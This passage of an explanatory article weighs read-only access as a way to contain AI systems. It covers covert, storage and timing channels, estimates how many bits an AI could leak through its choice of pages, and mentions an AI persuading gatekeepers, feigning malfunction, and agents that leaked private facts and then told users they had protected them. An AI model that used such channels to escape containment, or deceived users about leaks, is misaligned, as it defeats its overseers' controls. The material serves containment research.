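# Read-only access as a way to contain AI systems, and why it may leave loopholes

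## What read-only access means and why it was proposed as containment

Read-only access is permission to fetch information from a system without permission to change it. Readers of a newspaper's website have this kind of access, since only the newspaper's staff can edit it. In AI safety, read-only access also serves as a form of containment, or boxing, which means limiting what an AI system can affect by limiting its connections. The hope is that an AI system allowed to read web pages, files or database records, but not alter them, can know a great deal without doing damage. Doubts about this scheme go back at least to 2002. Fetching a page has effects of its own, which a sufficiently capable system might use.

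### Reading and writing

Read-only access is like letting a library visitor consult books but not mark them. Reading gives the visitor information without changing the book, while underlining a sentence would be writing. The distinction is less clear if the library keeps its books in a back room and the visitor has to request them on paper slips. A librarian fetches the book and files the slip in a drawer, so the request leaves a new piece of paper in the library even though the visitor has not marked any book.

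A system's state is everything it stores and can later show. The library's state covers the books, the catalogue and the drawer of slips, while a computer's covers files, pages, logs and counters. The new slip is a side effect, a change of state caused by an action with a different stated purpose, in this case reading.

The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's computer security criteria from the 1980s, defines a read as an operation whose only result is that information flows from an object to a subject. The subject is the active party, such as a person or a running program. The object holds the information and is usually something like a file, though the examples include printers and clocks. A write is defined the same way, except that information flows from the subject to the object. NIST, the US standards institute, still defines reading in nearly the same way.

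The word "only" makes that definition strict. Filling in the visitor's slip was not part of a read in this sense, because the slip carried information from the visitor to the library. Glancing at a clock on the wall would count as a read. Fetching something over a network rarely does, because the reader first has to send a request. Working systems therefore use looser definitions of reading, which vary by type of system.

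Read permission lets a program open a file and copy its contents, but saving changes requires write permission. The restriction applies only to that program, so others with write permission can still change the file. Many operating systems also record when a program last opened a file, so even reading can change stored data.

Databases offer a form of read-only access that looks stricter. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a user can declare a transaction (a group of commands carried out as one unit) to be read-only. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* manual page, the database then refuses commands that insert, update or delete records, create or drop tables, or change permissions. It still accepts additions to temporary tables, and according to the manual, this "high-level notion of read-only" does not prevent all writes to disk. An administrator can make read-only the default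 for a whole session, but a command within the session can override that default for a single transaction, so the default alone does not restrict a program that is free to send any command. Google sells a hosted version of PostgreSQL with another read-only setting. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes this setting as more robust than the standard options and suggests it for uses including sessions that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

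Every request on the web names a method. GET asks for a page, POST hands data to the site for processing, PUT replaces something and DELETE removes it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, defines a class of "safe" methods that are "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. The class includes GET, HEAD, which fetches only a description of the page, and two methods for querying and testing connections. It exists so that search engines' crawlers, and browsers that load pages in advance, can send safe requests automatically without their operators having to worry about causing harm.

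This definition covers what the client requests but not what the server does. Most servers add a line to a log file for every request, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account. Fielding acknowledges both and says that the client did not request the extra behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it". That divides blame sensibly between a browser and a website, but containing an AI system requires a limit on what actually happens, which the standard does not provide.

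### Why it looks safe

The simplest way to contain an AI system is to cut it off completely. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. They write that such a system is safe but useless. It cannot cure a disease or design anything, because nothing it works out reaches a person.

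Most useful work also requires outside information. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or last week's court ruling needs an answer based on current documents, and the system's operators can seldom predict which documents those will be. Read-only access seems to solve this problem by letting the system retrieve information without letting it change anything outside. If the system can do harm only by changing things, it can safely be given any amount of information.

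Restricting access is also attractive because it does not depend on what the system is trying to do. *AI Boxing*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, records the common belief that a boxed AI will be harmless even if it is unfriendly. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on AI systems that only answer questions, argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but would all agree that a safe question-answerer stays in its box and answers accurately. Specifying that much should be far easier than specifying a whole set of values.

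A read-only rule shares this advantage. It takes one line to state, people who disagree about ethics can agree on it, and engineers can enforce it without understanding how the AI works inside. Engineers also have most of the tools already, since databases and web filters had such settings long before anyone considered using them on an AI.

### Degrees of access

Read-only access lies somewhere between complete disconnection and full access. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, mention complete disconnection as a way to test whether an AI is safe.

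One step up is the oracle, an AI system that may only answer questions. People decide what to tell it and read what it writes. They can narrow the exchange further, for instance by allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

With read-only access, the system fetches material itself. In practice it usually answers questions as well, so it resembles an oracle that can also look things up. The important difference is that it chooses what to read. An oracle's operators can inspect every document before the system receives it, whereas a read-only system writes its own requests, and its operators find out what it asked for when it asks or afterwards. Full access also lets the system act, by posting, sending messages, buying things and running programs on other people's machines.

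Real products mix these settings. The programmer Simon Willison describes an OpenAI coding agent whose internet access is off by default. A user who turns it on can restrict the agent to an allow-list (a list of the only sites it may visit) and can use a drop-down menu to limit its requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which the web standard treats as read-only. OpenAI warns on the same screen that internet access carries risks, including leaks of code or secrets, and recommends allowing only the sites and methods that the work needs. OpenAI evidently regards the limit on methods as a way to reduce risk and does not promise complete containment.

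The amount of access that counts as cautious has grown. Yudkowsky and Soares recall on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site that sceptics used to object that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action. The two now find the idea of a box "rather quaint", because developers connect their systems to the internet, let them run arbitrary code and give them access to people's email. OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model with a text-based browser, was already following links on the live web in 2021. A developer who gives an AI read-only access today is stricter than many competitors, though twenty years ago the same access would have counted as opening the box.

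### Where the idea and the doubts come from

In 2002 Yudkowsky raised an early doubt about containment. He was arguing with people who proposed to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, and he thought a mind well beyond human level would persuade someone to let it out. To make the point, he played the AI in a private chat while a sceptic played the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a contained system and could release it. He played against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, for at least two hours each time, and staked $10 and then $20 on getting out. After the second game he wrote a protocol setting out the rules for anyone who wanted to try again.

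In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. It does not count if the gatekeeper merely allows something in the story that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose", such as accepting a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or granting "input-only access" to an internet connection that can send arbitrary GET commands. So a player who gives the AI read-only access to the web has not lost the game, though in Yudkowsky's view a real gatekeeper who did so would have given the AI a way to escape.

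This is weak evidence against read-only access. Yudkowsky says "obviously" but names no mechanism and gives no argument. Neither game tested the claim, and the rule exists to keep such cases out of the scoring. He did suggest a variant in which the AI could also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third party as judge. The most important word is probably "arbitrary", because an AI that can compose any request decides what goes out over the connection, whatever the connection is for.

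About ten years later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied the subject more systematically in *Thinking inside the box*. The paper is about oracles, which they define as AIs that do not act in the world except by answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, covers physical controls such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker, and keeping moving parts out of the system's reach. It also covers limits on information, known there as "epistemic capability control", which include limits on both what goes into the system and what comes out.

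The paper ranks these measures by usefulness. Narrowing the output ranks first and would be very useful, because a system that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs much longer to manipulate anyone. The others, from most to least useful, are resetting the system after each run, running it inside nested simulated computers, and restricting its input. Restricting input ranks last because nobody can tell how much a given input reveals. Any question carries hints about the person asking it and the world they live in, and a system that reasons better than its operators will extract more from those hints than they can foresee, so they could reveal a great deal without ever finding out.

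If anything, that ranking favours read-only access, because if withholding information does little to contain a system, supplying it should add little risk. But the argument assumes a superintelligence, and for a weaker system, what it reads could matter more. The argument also deals with input that people supply. To read the web, a system has to send requests, which are a form of output, so an operator who connects an oracle to the web to give it more input also unintentionally loosens the limit on its output.

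### What the worry assumes

A search engine's crawler sends GET requests all day, and nobody worries about containing it. Read-only access is a concern only if the system has an aim that the restriction frustrates, the restriction leaves an opening, and the system is capable enough to notice and use it.

Barrett and Baum model the catastrophic version of the worry as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to the conditions behind it. In their model, the catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold: an AI can improve itself into a superintelligence, someone builds an AI that does, containment fails, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. Either successful containment or safe goals would therefore prevent the catastrophe, so containment matters when the AI's goals are unsafe. Barrett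 and Baum assign no probabilities. They also use the word "containment" more broadly, for any measure that keeps an AI from gaining decisive power over humanity, including other AIs that hold it in check.

A system does not have to be superintelligent to cause smaller harms, such as leaking a confidential file, and the aim that containment blocks does not have to be hostile. The system may be trying to find a figure that is behind a login page, or to follow an instruction it picked up from a page somebody else wrote.

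Barrett and Baum, drawing on Bostrom, list several ways an AI might escape containment. It might persuade or trick its gatekeepers, or pretend to malfunction so that someone temporarily switches the containment off. It might also interact with the outside world in some way the designers failed to anticipate. This last possibility is the most relevant to read-only schemes, because even ordinary operations described as "read-only" in the database manual and the web standard can have side effects, such as a write to disk or a line in a log. These side effects are probably useless to anybody most of the time, but the concern is that an AI could sometimes use them to escape.

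Exceptions could arise at four points in a single read. The request may reveal something to whoever receives it. Processing the request may change the state of the machine at the other end. The material that comes back may contain more than the facts the system was looking for. Finally, the system gives its answer to a person, who may act on it. This last issue arises even for an oracle with no connection, and a rule against writing does not resolve it.

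## How a program that may only read can still send information

Computer scientists were studying how a program can leak information by reading long before anyone applied the problem to AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing on what it has seen. In one of his examples, a program sends a stream of data to an accomplice just by opening files to read them.

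### The confinement problem

Suppose a company runs its payroll through a program it rents from somebody else. The program needs the salaries to work out the tax, and the company wants to be sure nobody else gets them. Lampson calls the company's side the customer and the rented program the service.

Access controls in 1973 could already keep the service away from the customer's other files. Lampson saw two ways the service could still harm the customer, by doing its job badly or by leaking the salaries to its owner. Bad work produces wrong answers, which the customer can use as evidence to claim compensation. A leak usually leaves no evidence, since the payslips are still correct.

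Lampson defined confining a program as running it so that it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it. He wanted a method that would work on any program, including one written to leak information. He did not require every program to keep working under confinement, and the system could halt one that tried to escape.

An operator who gives an AI system read-only access is in much the same position as the customer. The main difference is what counts as a leak. Lampson was protecting secrets the customer had handed over, whereas the operator has to worry about any message that reaches the outside, even one that contains no secrets, such as a request for help.

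### Three kinds of channel

A channel is any path by which information passes from one party to another, intended or not. Lampson listed every leak he could think of and classified the channels behind them as storage, legitimate or covert.

A storage channel uses anything that the service can change and another program can later examine. The service might write the salaries into a permanent file in its owner's directory. It might also create a temporary file, as most programs need to do, and the owner could learn something by periodically checking whether the file exists. A ban on writing prevents both methods.

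Legitimate channels carry output that the service is meant to send to someone other than the customer. Lampson's example is the bill, because the service's owner has to get a copy and the service can hide information in the amount. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A bill of up to $100 in whole cents has 10,000 possible values, so it can carry a little over 13 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that getting it to zero would take much more drastic measures. The requests an AI system makes when it reads the web are similar to the bill, because the website has to receive each request and the AI system decides what to ask for.

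A covert channel carries information through something that was not built for communication. For example, a service can alternate between heavy computation and waiting for the disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern through changes in its own speed. The channel is noisy and probably slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would still get the message through as long as the service had any effect on the machine, however small.

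The terms have shifted since then. Lampson counted file locks as storage. According to Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, Richard Kemmerer later defined a channel as covert if it used something other than ordinary data, such as a file lock or a flag showing that a device is busy. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reports that researchers had come to call both storage and timing channels covert, and jokes that they could not tell the two apart.

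### Signalling by opening a file

Many systems block a program from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading, because the reader could otherwise get a mix of the old and new versions. Suppose the service may only read, but its owner runs a second program, outside the confinement, that may write to the same file. If the second program tries to open the file while the service has it open, it gets an error. If the service has closed the file, the attempt succeeds. The owner can treat an error as a 1 and a success as a 0, so the service can send one bit without writing anything, by keeping the file open or closing it.

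Each program runs at its own pace, so the receiver also needs a signal that a new bit is ready, or it might record the same one twice. Lampson's solution uses two more files. The service opens or closes the data file to set the bit, then opens a second file to signal that the bit is ready. The receiver records the bit and opens a third file to acknowledge it. The service then closes the second file, the receiver closes the third, and they can start on the next bit. Lampson credits this example, and the one about machine load, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

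A visitor to a reference library could also send one bit of information just by choosing whether to take an atlas to her table. A friend who asks for the atlas at the desk will either get it or find out that somebody is using it.

The Orange Book strictly defines a read as an operation in which information flows only towards the reader. Opening a file and locking it does not meet that definition, though nearly every working system would treat it as a read. The signal gets through because the file is live and shared, so someone else can see at once what the confined program does. Lampson's remedy was to have the system copy the file whenever someone else tried to write to it, and let the confined program go on reading the copy.

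Even without a lock, reading can leave a trace that another program can detect. On the Multicians website, T. H. Van Vleck recalls discussing the security of Multics, an early shared operating system, with Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, in about 1976. Van Vleck told him that channels based on timing did not matter because they were too slow and noisy to send a signal effectively. A few days later, Mullen showed him two programs running on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Whatever Van Vleck typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter.

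Mullen's two programs only read a public file. A computer keeps recently used pages of a file in its main memory, which is much faster than the disk. The sending program either read certain pages or left them alone. The receiving program then read the same pages and timed each read. A quick read meant the page was already in memory, so the sender had probably just used it. The channel ran at about the speed of a teletype. Van Vleck concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel", and noted that blocking this one would require extra bookkeeping and extra reads throughout the memory system.

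Some signals of this kind don't need a clock. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe two programs that share a disk. The sender reads a track on one side of the disk arm's resting position to send a 1, or on the other side to send a 0, and the arm stays where the read left it. The receiver then requests a track near each of the two places. The track that arrives first shows where the arm was, and therefore which bit the sender chose.

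### Lampson's rules and what they cost

Before giving any rules, Lampson assumes that a confined program keeps no memory between calls. Otherwise it could collect the salaries today and give them to its owner when the owner calls it tomorrow. This condition was easy to meet in 1973, but an AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations and serves several people does not meet it.

Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This ensures confinement, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because it also rules out calls to the operating system, including those that happen automatically when a program reads from a disk or takes its turn on the processor. Crowell and colleagues point out that a totally isolated program could not use a shared processor or even report its results.

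The transitivity rule is looser. It lets a confined program call other programs, but any program that the customer does not trust must be confined too. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, has to be an exception because nothing else could confine it. The customer must therefore trust the supervisor not to leak information or help other programs leak it. To deserve that trust, the supervisor must be written so that every channel is found and blocked. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, though later researchers tried to prove that information could not flow where it shouldn't. An AI system with web access breaks the transitivity rule with its first request, because the website it calls is an outside program that the operator cannot confine.

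Under the masking rule, the customer decides what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admits that letting customers set their own bills sounds absurd, but he compares it to a company sending out a purchase order. The supplier publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the supplier can turn down the job. If the bill depends only on what the customer ordered, the service cannot hide information in it. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), a US government handbook, treats the bill as a fairly easy case. One of its solutions is to give everybody the same fixed limits on processor time and disk use instead of charging for actual use.

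The enforcement rule makes masking work for covert channels. The supervisor must ensure that the program's visible effect on the machine matches what the customer specified. It might have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk reads, so that an observer sees the same pattern whatever the program is doing. Lampson thought this was simple in concept but might use a lot of computing resources.

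A recent defence for AI agents shows how much extra traffic masking can require. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied how much a website can learn from the links that an agent follows. Their defence fetches everything that a page links to, whatever the user asked, and the agent then chooses among the results without the website being able to observe its choice. When the agent needs something further, the system mixes that request with others picked at random. This is masking in Lampson's sense, since the agent's interests no longer determine most of the requests the website receives. The defence more than quadrupled the number of pages fetched per question, from 6.5 to 27.9 on one set of questions and from 5.9 to 26.4 on another. The website's score for working out what the user had asked, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on the first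 set, so the defence greatly reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

For customers who would not pay for full enforcement, Lampson suggested the cheaper option of accepting some leakage and limiting how much information the channel can carry.

### Lipner's comment and the official limits

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner asked which of these channels a real operating system could close. Lipner worked at MITRE, a non-profit that did research for the US military. Military computers had to keep secret files apart from unclassified ones, and a common rule stopped a program that had read secret material from writing to anything less secret. Lipner argued that rules of this kind could deal with storage channels.

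Timing channels were harder to close. Lipner proposed showing each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, so that it could not use its clock to detect another program's heavy disk use. But people using the machine can still time the arrival of their results with a watch. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, while closing covert ones seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He thought closing covert channels might be impossible where programs share physical hardware.

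Lipner had said that either of two rules would close the storage channels. One of them gives every new file the same classification as the most secret thing its creator has read. In *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal MIT working paper, Saltzer (1975) pointed out that this rule hides the contents of the new files, but other programs might still be able to see that the files exist. A program could then send a 10-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files and letting an outsider count them.

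Lipner's view of how much such defenses slow a computer now looks somewhat too pessimistic. The National Computer Security Center describes a later technique called "fuzzy time", which randomly varies the relation between real time and the time that programs see. It slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6%. Another technique runs decoy programs that disturb the shared resource at random. This can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but it slows down everything else as well. Both techniques reduce a channel's capacity without eliminating the channel, so they don't contradict his doubt that anyone could eliminate covert channels on shared hardware.

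The US Defense Department adopted Lampson's fallback. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, calls a covert channel "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to log any use of a channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. These thresholds were a compromise between security and speed. Millen points out that even a limit of 1 bit per second is not very reassuring if the secret is short. At that rate, a 512-bit encryption key leaks in less than nine minutes.

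### How much a choice of page can carry

Requesting a web page can leave a record in the server's log, which is a more obvious trace than a lock or a cached page of memory. A program that picks one of *N* web pages conveys log₂ *N* bits to anyone who sees the log, as long as it is free to pick any of them and the observer knows what each choice stands for. That is 1 bit for two pages, 2 bits for four, and 10 bits for 1,024 (2¹⁰).

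Five hundred reads from those 1,024 pages can therefore carry 5,000 bits. Computers usually store an English letter in 8 bits, so this comes to 625 characters, or about 100 words. The pages can be ordinary, since the program encodes the message in which pages it reads and in what order. If the log recorded only the number of visits to each page, not their order, the same 500 reads could still carry nearly 1,400 bits.

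Restricting which pages a program may read reduces the information it can send by less than one might expect. Cutting the list from about a million pages to 1,024 removes 99.9% of the pages but only halves the information each read can send, from 20 bits to 10. Cutting the number of reads reduces the total in direct proportion, so a program limited to 50 reads can send a tenth as much as one limited to 500.

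A hundred words is also a low estimate for a sender and receiver that share a good language model. Text is partly predictable, so a code can give short labels to likely words and long ones to unlikely words. Under the method that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes, a word the model gave a probability of one half takes about 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 takes about 10. How short the message gets depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the text. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports best results of 0.85 bits per character on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.58 for gzip, a standard compression program. At 0.85 bits per character, 5,000 bits hold nearly 1,000 words. Better models can therefore send more text through the same channel, even if the operator's limits don't change.

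Real channels also make mistakes. Pages may load from a stored copy without reaching the website, and other visitors add to the log. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as one likes. The idea goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory in 1948. For a signal with two values that comes out wrong with probability *p*, MIT's *18.310 lecture notes* give the capacity as 1 − H(*p*) bits per use, where

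H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Suppose the signal is wrong 40% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. H(0.4) is about 0.971, so the capacity is about 0.029 bits per use. The simplest way to use such a channel is to repeat each bit many times and go with the majority. After 101 repeats, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. Codes that spread a long message over many uses can get close to one bit per 34 uses with almost no errors. If the sender sends faster than the capacity, the chance of decoding the message correctly falls towards zero, whatever the code.

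At that rate, the 5,000-bit message would take about 172,000 uses, or two days at one use per second. A signal carries no information only if it is wrong exactly half the time. Otherwise, noise only slows the channel. This can make the channel too slow to matter if the system runs for an hour, but it helps much less if the system runs for months. Mullen had made the same argument to Van Vleck about the X's in his output.

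Liang and colleagues tested something close to the ideal case with real AI agents. A website offered an agent four links, only one of which matched what it was looking for, and the researchers tried to identify that link from the agent's requests. The agent's choice of link gave them the right answer in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. A choice among four equally likely links can convey at most 2 bits, and at this error rate it conveys about 1.6 if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong links. The timing of requests gave them the right answer only 58.6% of the time. For present-day agents, the choice of what to read therefore seems to leak more than the timing effects that worried Lipner.

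### Who is at the other end

These numbers matter only if a person or program receives the signal. Shannon described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message from another. Millen (1987) applied a similar test to computer security, in which information has flowed if one user can deduce something about another user's inputs from what he can observe. If the website deletes its log after a week and nobody has looked at it, the 500 reads have conveyed no information to anyone.

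If a program sends a message on purpose, the receiver must know the code and watch the right place, often at the right time. According to Millen's 20-year review, someone must plant the sending program, which must then find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period while a partner program runs alongside, without either program setting off an alarm. A contained AI system might have trouble arranging any of this if it has never been in contact with the receiver. Two copies of the same model would have an easier time, since they already share the predictions that a compact code requires and might settle on the same code independently.

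An observer can learn about a read-only program without its cooperation. Shmatikov calls this a side channel. In one of his examples, somebody who counts pizza deliveries to the Pentagon could guess that the staff are working late, even though the staff are not trying to tell anyone. Most of the evidence from current AI agents involves side channels. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 sites to answer one question. They took the position of an internet provider that can see which sites the agent contacts and when, but cannot see any page or search term. By their own measure of similarity, they recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the user's prompt.

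Telling an agent to be discreet does not reliably prevent leaks. *AgentTell* (2026) reports that agents revealed private facts about the user through the options they clicked, despite explicit privacy instructions, and often assured the user afterwards that they had protected those facts. The experiment used simple websites that the researchers had built, so the effect might be weaker elsewhere. These studies show leaks to an observer, but they do not show an AI system using its reads to send a message of its own.

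The operator can read the logs too, which should discourage some senders. But the National Computer Security Center warns that an auditor often cannot tell covert channel use from innocent activity, and cannot recover the message if the sender encrypted it first. An operator who saw the 500 reads would probably mistake them for extensive research.

According to Millen, for many years nobody said publicly whether anyone had actually used a covert channel maliciously, because the subject was so sensitive. Then someone asked Bob Morris at a workshop, and he answered "Yes." Millen's account gives no further details.

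## Why a web request meant for reading can change a website

The 500 reads in the previous section's example only added lines to the website's log, but some reads change much more. In May 2005, Google released a program that fetched web pages in advance to save its users time, and within days people were losing data from web applications. The program fetched pages with GET requests, which are meant for reading, but the applications deleted data in response to some of those requests.

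### What happens when somebody requests a page

When somebody clicks a link to a recipe, the browser uses the link's address to find the right server and sends it a short request. The request names a method, in this case GET, and gives the rest of the address, which might be "/recipes/42". Lines called headers add details such as the reader's preferred language. If she has logged in, they usually include a cookie, a token that identifies her to the site. A GET request normally ends with the headers, while a POST request also has a body, which might hold a comment or a completed form.

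A program on the server then handles the message. Many sites keep a folder of finished pages and send back a copy of the right one, but Fielding points out in the official text of *HTTP Semantics*, published by the RFC Editor, that nothing requires this. The address may instead lead to a set of database records, or to a program that the server runs with the request as its input. On receiving "GET /recipes/42", such a program could look up the recipe, add one to a counter of visits or delete the recipe. The programmer chose what it does, and the address doesn't show what that is.

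Finally, the server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success or 403 for a refusal, and usually a page. The browser receives no other information about what the server did. A program that sends a copy of the recipe and then deletes the original can return the same reply as one that leaves the original alone.

### What the standard means by "safe"

Fielding writes that the web's protocol "cannot be defined in terms of what occurs behind the interface". The standard can only specify the form of the messages, what the sender means by them and how the recipient should behave. A request's method therefore indicates the client's purpose and what the client would count as success.

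The definition of a safe method is based on what the client requests, not what the server does. It adds that reasonable use should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden, but it does not stop a server from doing something "potentially harmful" or "not entirely read-only" in response.

A web request can be labelled as meant only for reading. The label shows what the sender wants, but it doesn't control what the website does with the request, so the request can still change the site.

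The site's owner is responsible for making sure that request methods labelled "safe", such as GET, are used only for reading. The HTTP standard published by the RFC Editor gives the example of editing software that puts its commands in the address, as in "page?do=delete". The owner "MUST disable or disallow" the deletion when the request uses a safe method. Otherwise, according to the standard, there will be "unfortunate side effects" when automated programs send a GET request to every link they find.

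In internet standards, a capitalised MUST marks an absolute requirement, but nothing in the network enforces this one. The machines that relay a request cannot detect what the server's program does with it. A site that breaks the rule works normally for human visitors, who click "delete" only when they want to delete something, so its programmers may not notice the mistake until an automated reader visits.

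### The Google Web Accelerator

Google released a test version of Web Accelerator in the first week of May 2005. This free browser plug-in for Windows kept copies of pages on the user's computer and on Google's servers. When a user opened a page, the plug-in also fetched pages it linked to before the user asked for them, so that the next one would appear at once. This practice is known as prefetching.

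One of the companies affected was the software firm 37signals. Users of Backpack, a personal organiser it had launched that same week, began to report that their pages were "disappearing". The company's warning to other developers, *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005), explains that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page, including links such as "delete this". *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reports that a few users also complained of deleted accounts on Backpack and on Basecamp, another 37signals product.

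Many delete links had an "Are you sure?" prompt, but it did not prevent these deletions. The prompt was a script in the page that ran when a person clicked the link. The accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the script never ran. The server could not detect whether anyone had seen the prompt, so it carried out the deletion.

Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, told Hicks that he could no longer use his web mail, apparently because the accelerator followed the "sign out" link as soon as he signed in. A reader of Signal v. Noise wrote that the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from his company's database.

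The blog post *google web accelerator vs rails* (2005) explains why search engine crawlers, which had been following links for years, had not already damaged these sites. Crawlers and shared caches were not logged in, so they never reached the pages with the delete links. The accelerator worked inside the user's browser and made its requests as the logged-in user. The applications had been breaking the rule all along, but their login pages had hidden the problem by keeping crawlers out.

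Google had tried to avoid links that performed actions. Marissa Mayer, who ran its consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator ignored links containing a question mark, because a link that performed a function such as a deletion would typically have one. Google's help page, which Deaton (2005) quoted to fellow WordPress developers that October in *Google Web Accelerator*, says it also skipped encrypted pages. With the question-mark rule, Google was guessing what a request would do from how its address looked. The rule would exclude "page?do=delete" but not "page/delete", although a server can run the same program for both. Mayer conceded that the assumption might be wrong, in which case Google would have to redesign how it chose links.

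### Who was at fault

Google's defenders cited the HTTP standard then in force, from 1999, which said that GET "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Prefetching, caching and web search all depend on that convention, and several programmers argued that the sites should fix their own software. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, admitted to Hicks that a deletion should technically use a button, which can send a POST request, rather than a link.

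David Heinemeier Hansson, a 37signals programmer who created Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building web applications, took the other side. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, he compared the program to a faulty car. In the discussion on Signal v. Noise, he argued that developers had treated pages behind a login as safe from automated readers, that a great many applications relied on this, and that Google had ignored it. "Having a standard is not an excuse for not looking out the windows," he wrote. Techdirt's *Google Plays The Blame Game On Accelerator* (2005) agreed that nobody should build a product on the assumption that everyone else will act perfectly.

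Developers also had a practical excuse. An ordinary link could send only a GET request, and a POST request needed either a form with a button or a script. Bicking (2005) complained in *Google at it again* that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which produced the standard for writing web pages, had never given developers a simple link that sends POST. He had pointed out in May that the browser maker Mozilla already had a form of prefetching but used it almost only where a site had asked for it.

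The 1999 standard left some room for argument because it said SHOULD NOT, which is weaker than MUST NOT. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, found that the official definition of SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for people who have understood the implications and weighed them carefully. He first concluded that putting delete links behind a login was an acceptable compromise, but changed his mind later that day because a malicious page on another site can make a visitor's browser request one of those links with the visitor's login attached. He then learned that switching to POST does not stop this kind of attack either, so following the standard prevents accidental changes but does not protect a site from deliberate attacks.

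Willison's change of mind is probably the best argument for Google's side, since it shows that the delete links were dangerous even without the accelerator. Two people who replied to Heinemeier Hansson also recalled an earlier warning, when search engines' crawlers damaged Instiki, a wiki program, by following links that restored old versions of pages. But Google was sending an automated reader into logged-in pages, which few such readers had visited before, and it could have copied an existing opt-in model. The sites were at fault under the standard, but Google could still have foreseen the damage, and the users who lost their pages had only installed a program to make browsing faster.

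### What Google and the site owners did

The accelerator marked each advance request with a header identifying it as a prefetch. Within 30 minutes of finding the cause, 37signals had set its servers to refuse any request with that header, and it published code so others could do the same. Some developers wanted a more lasting fix. One suggested changing Rails so that a programmer could make a delete link send a POST request just by setting an option.

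Google stopped offering the program for download on 11 May, less than a week after its release, saying the trial had reached its maximum number of users. The Register's *Google puts the brake on Web Accelerator* (2005) linked the halt to a separate fault that had caused the accelerator to store private pages and show them to other people. A Google representative denied any link to security fears, according to Neowin's *Google puts brakes on Accelerator*. The blog post *Google Is Not Limitless* (2005) noted soon afterwards that not everybody believed the official reason.

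The accelerator returned in October 2005, and the argument resumed. Heinemeier Hansson complained, and Tilkov (2005), in *GWA vs. RoR*, pointed to three other developers who had explained why he was wrong. Bicking thought the new version was somewhat better because it skipped addresses with question marks, which suggests that the May version had not always done so. But Andrews, in *Google Web Accelerator*, warned the WordPress developers that the program no longer sent the header that identified it. The block that 37signals had recommended relied on Google sending that header, so it stopped working.

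Google dropped the accelerator in early 2008, but prefetching continued. Chrome for Developers' *How Google Search uses speculation rules* describes how Chrome now fetches the first two results of a Google search before the user clicks on either. If a GET request to a public page caused a drastic change, this kind of prefetching would soon trigger it.

### Changes that ordinary reads make

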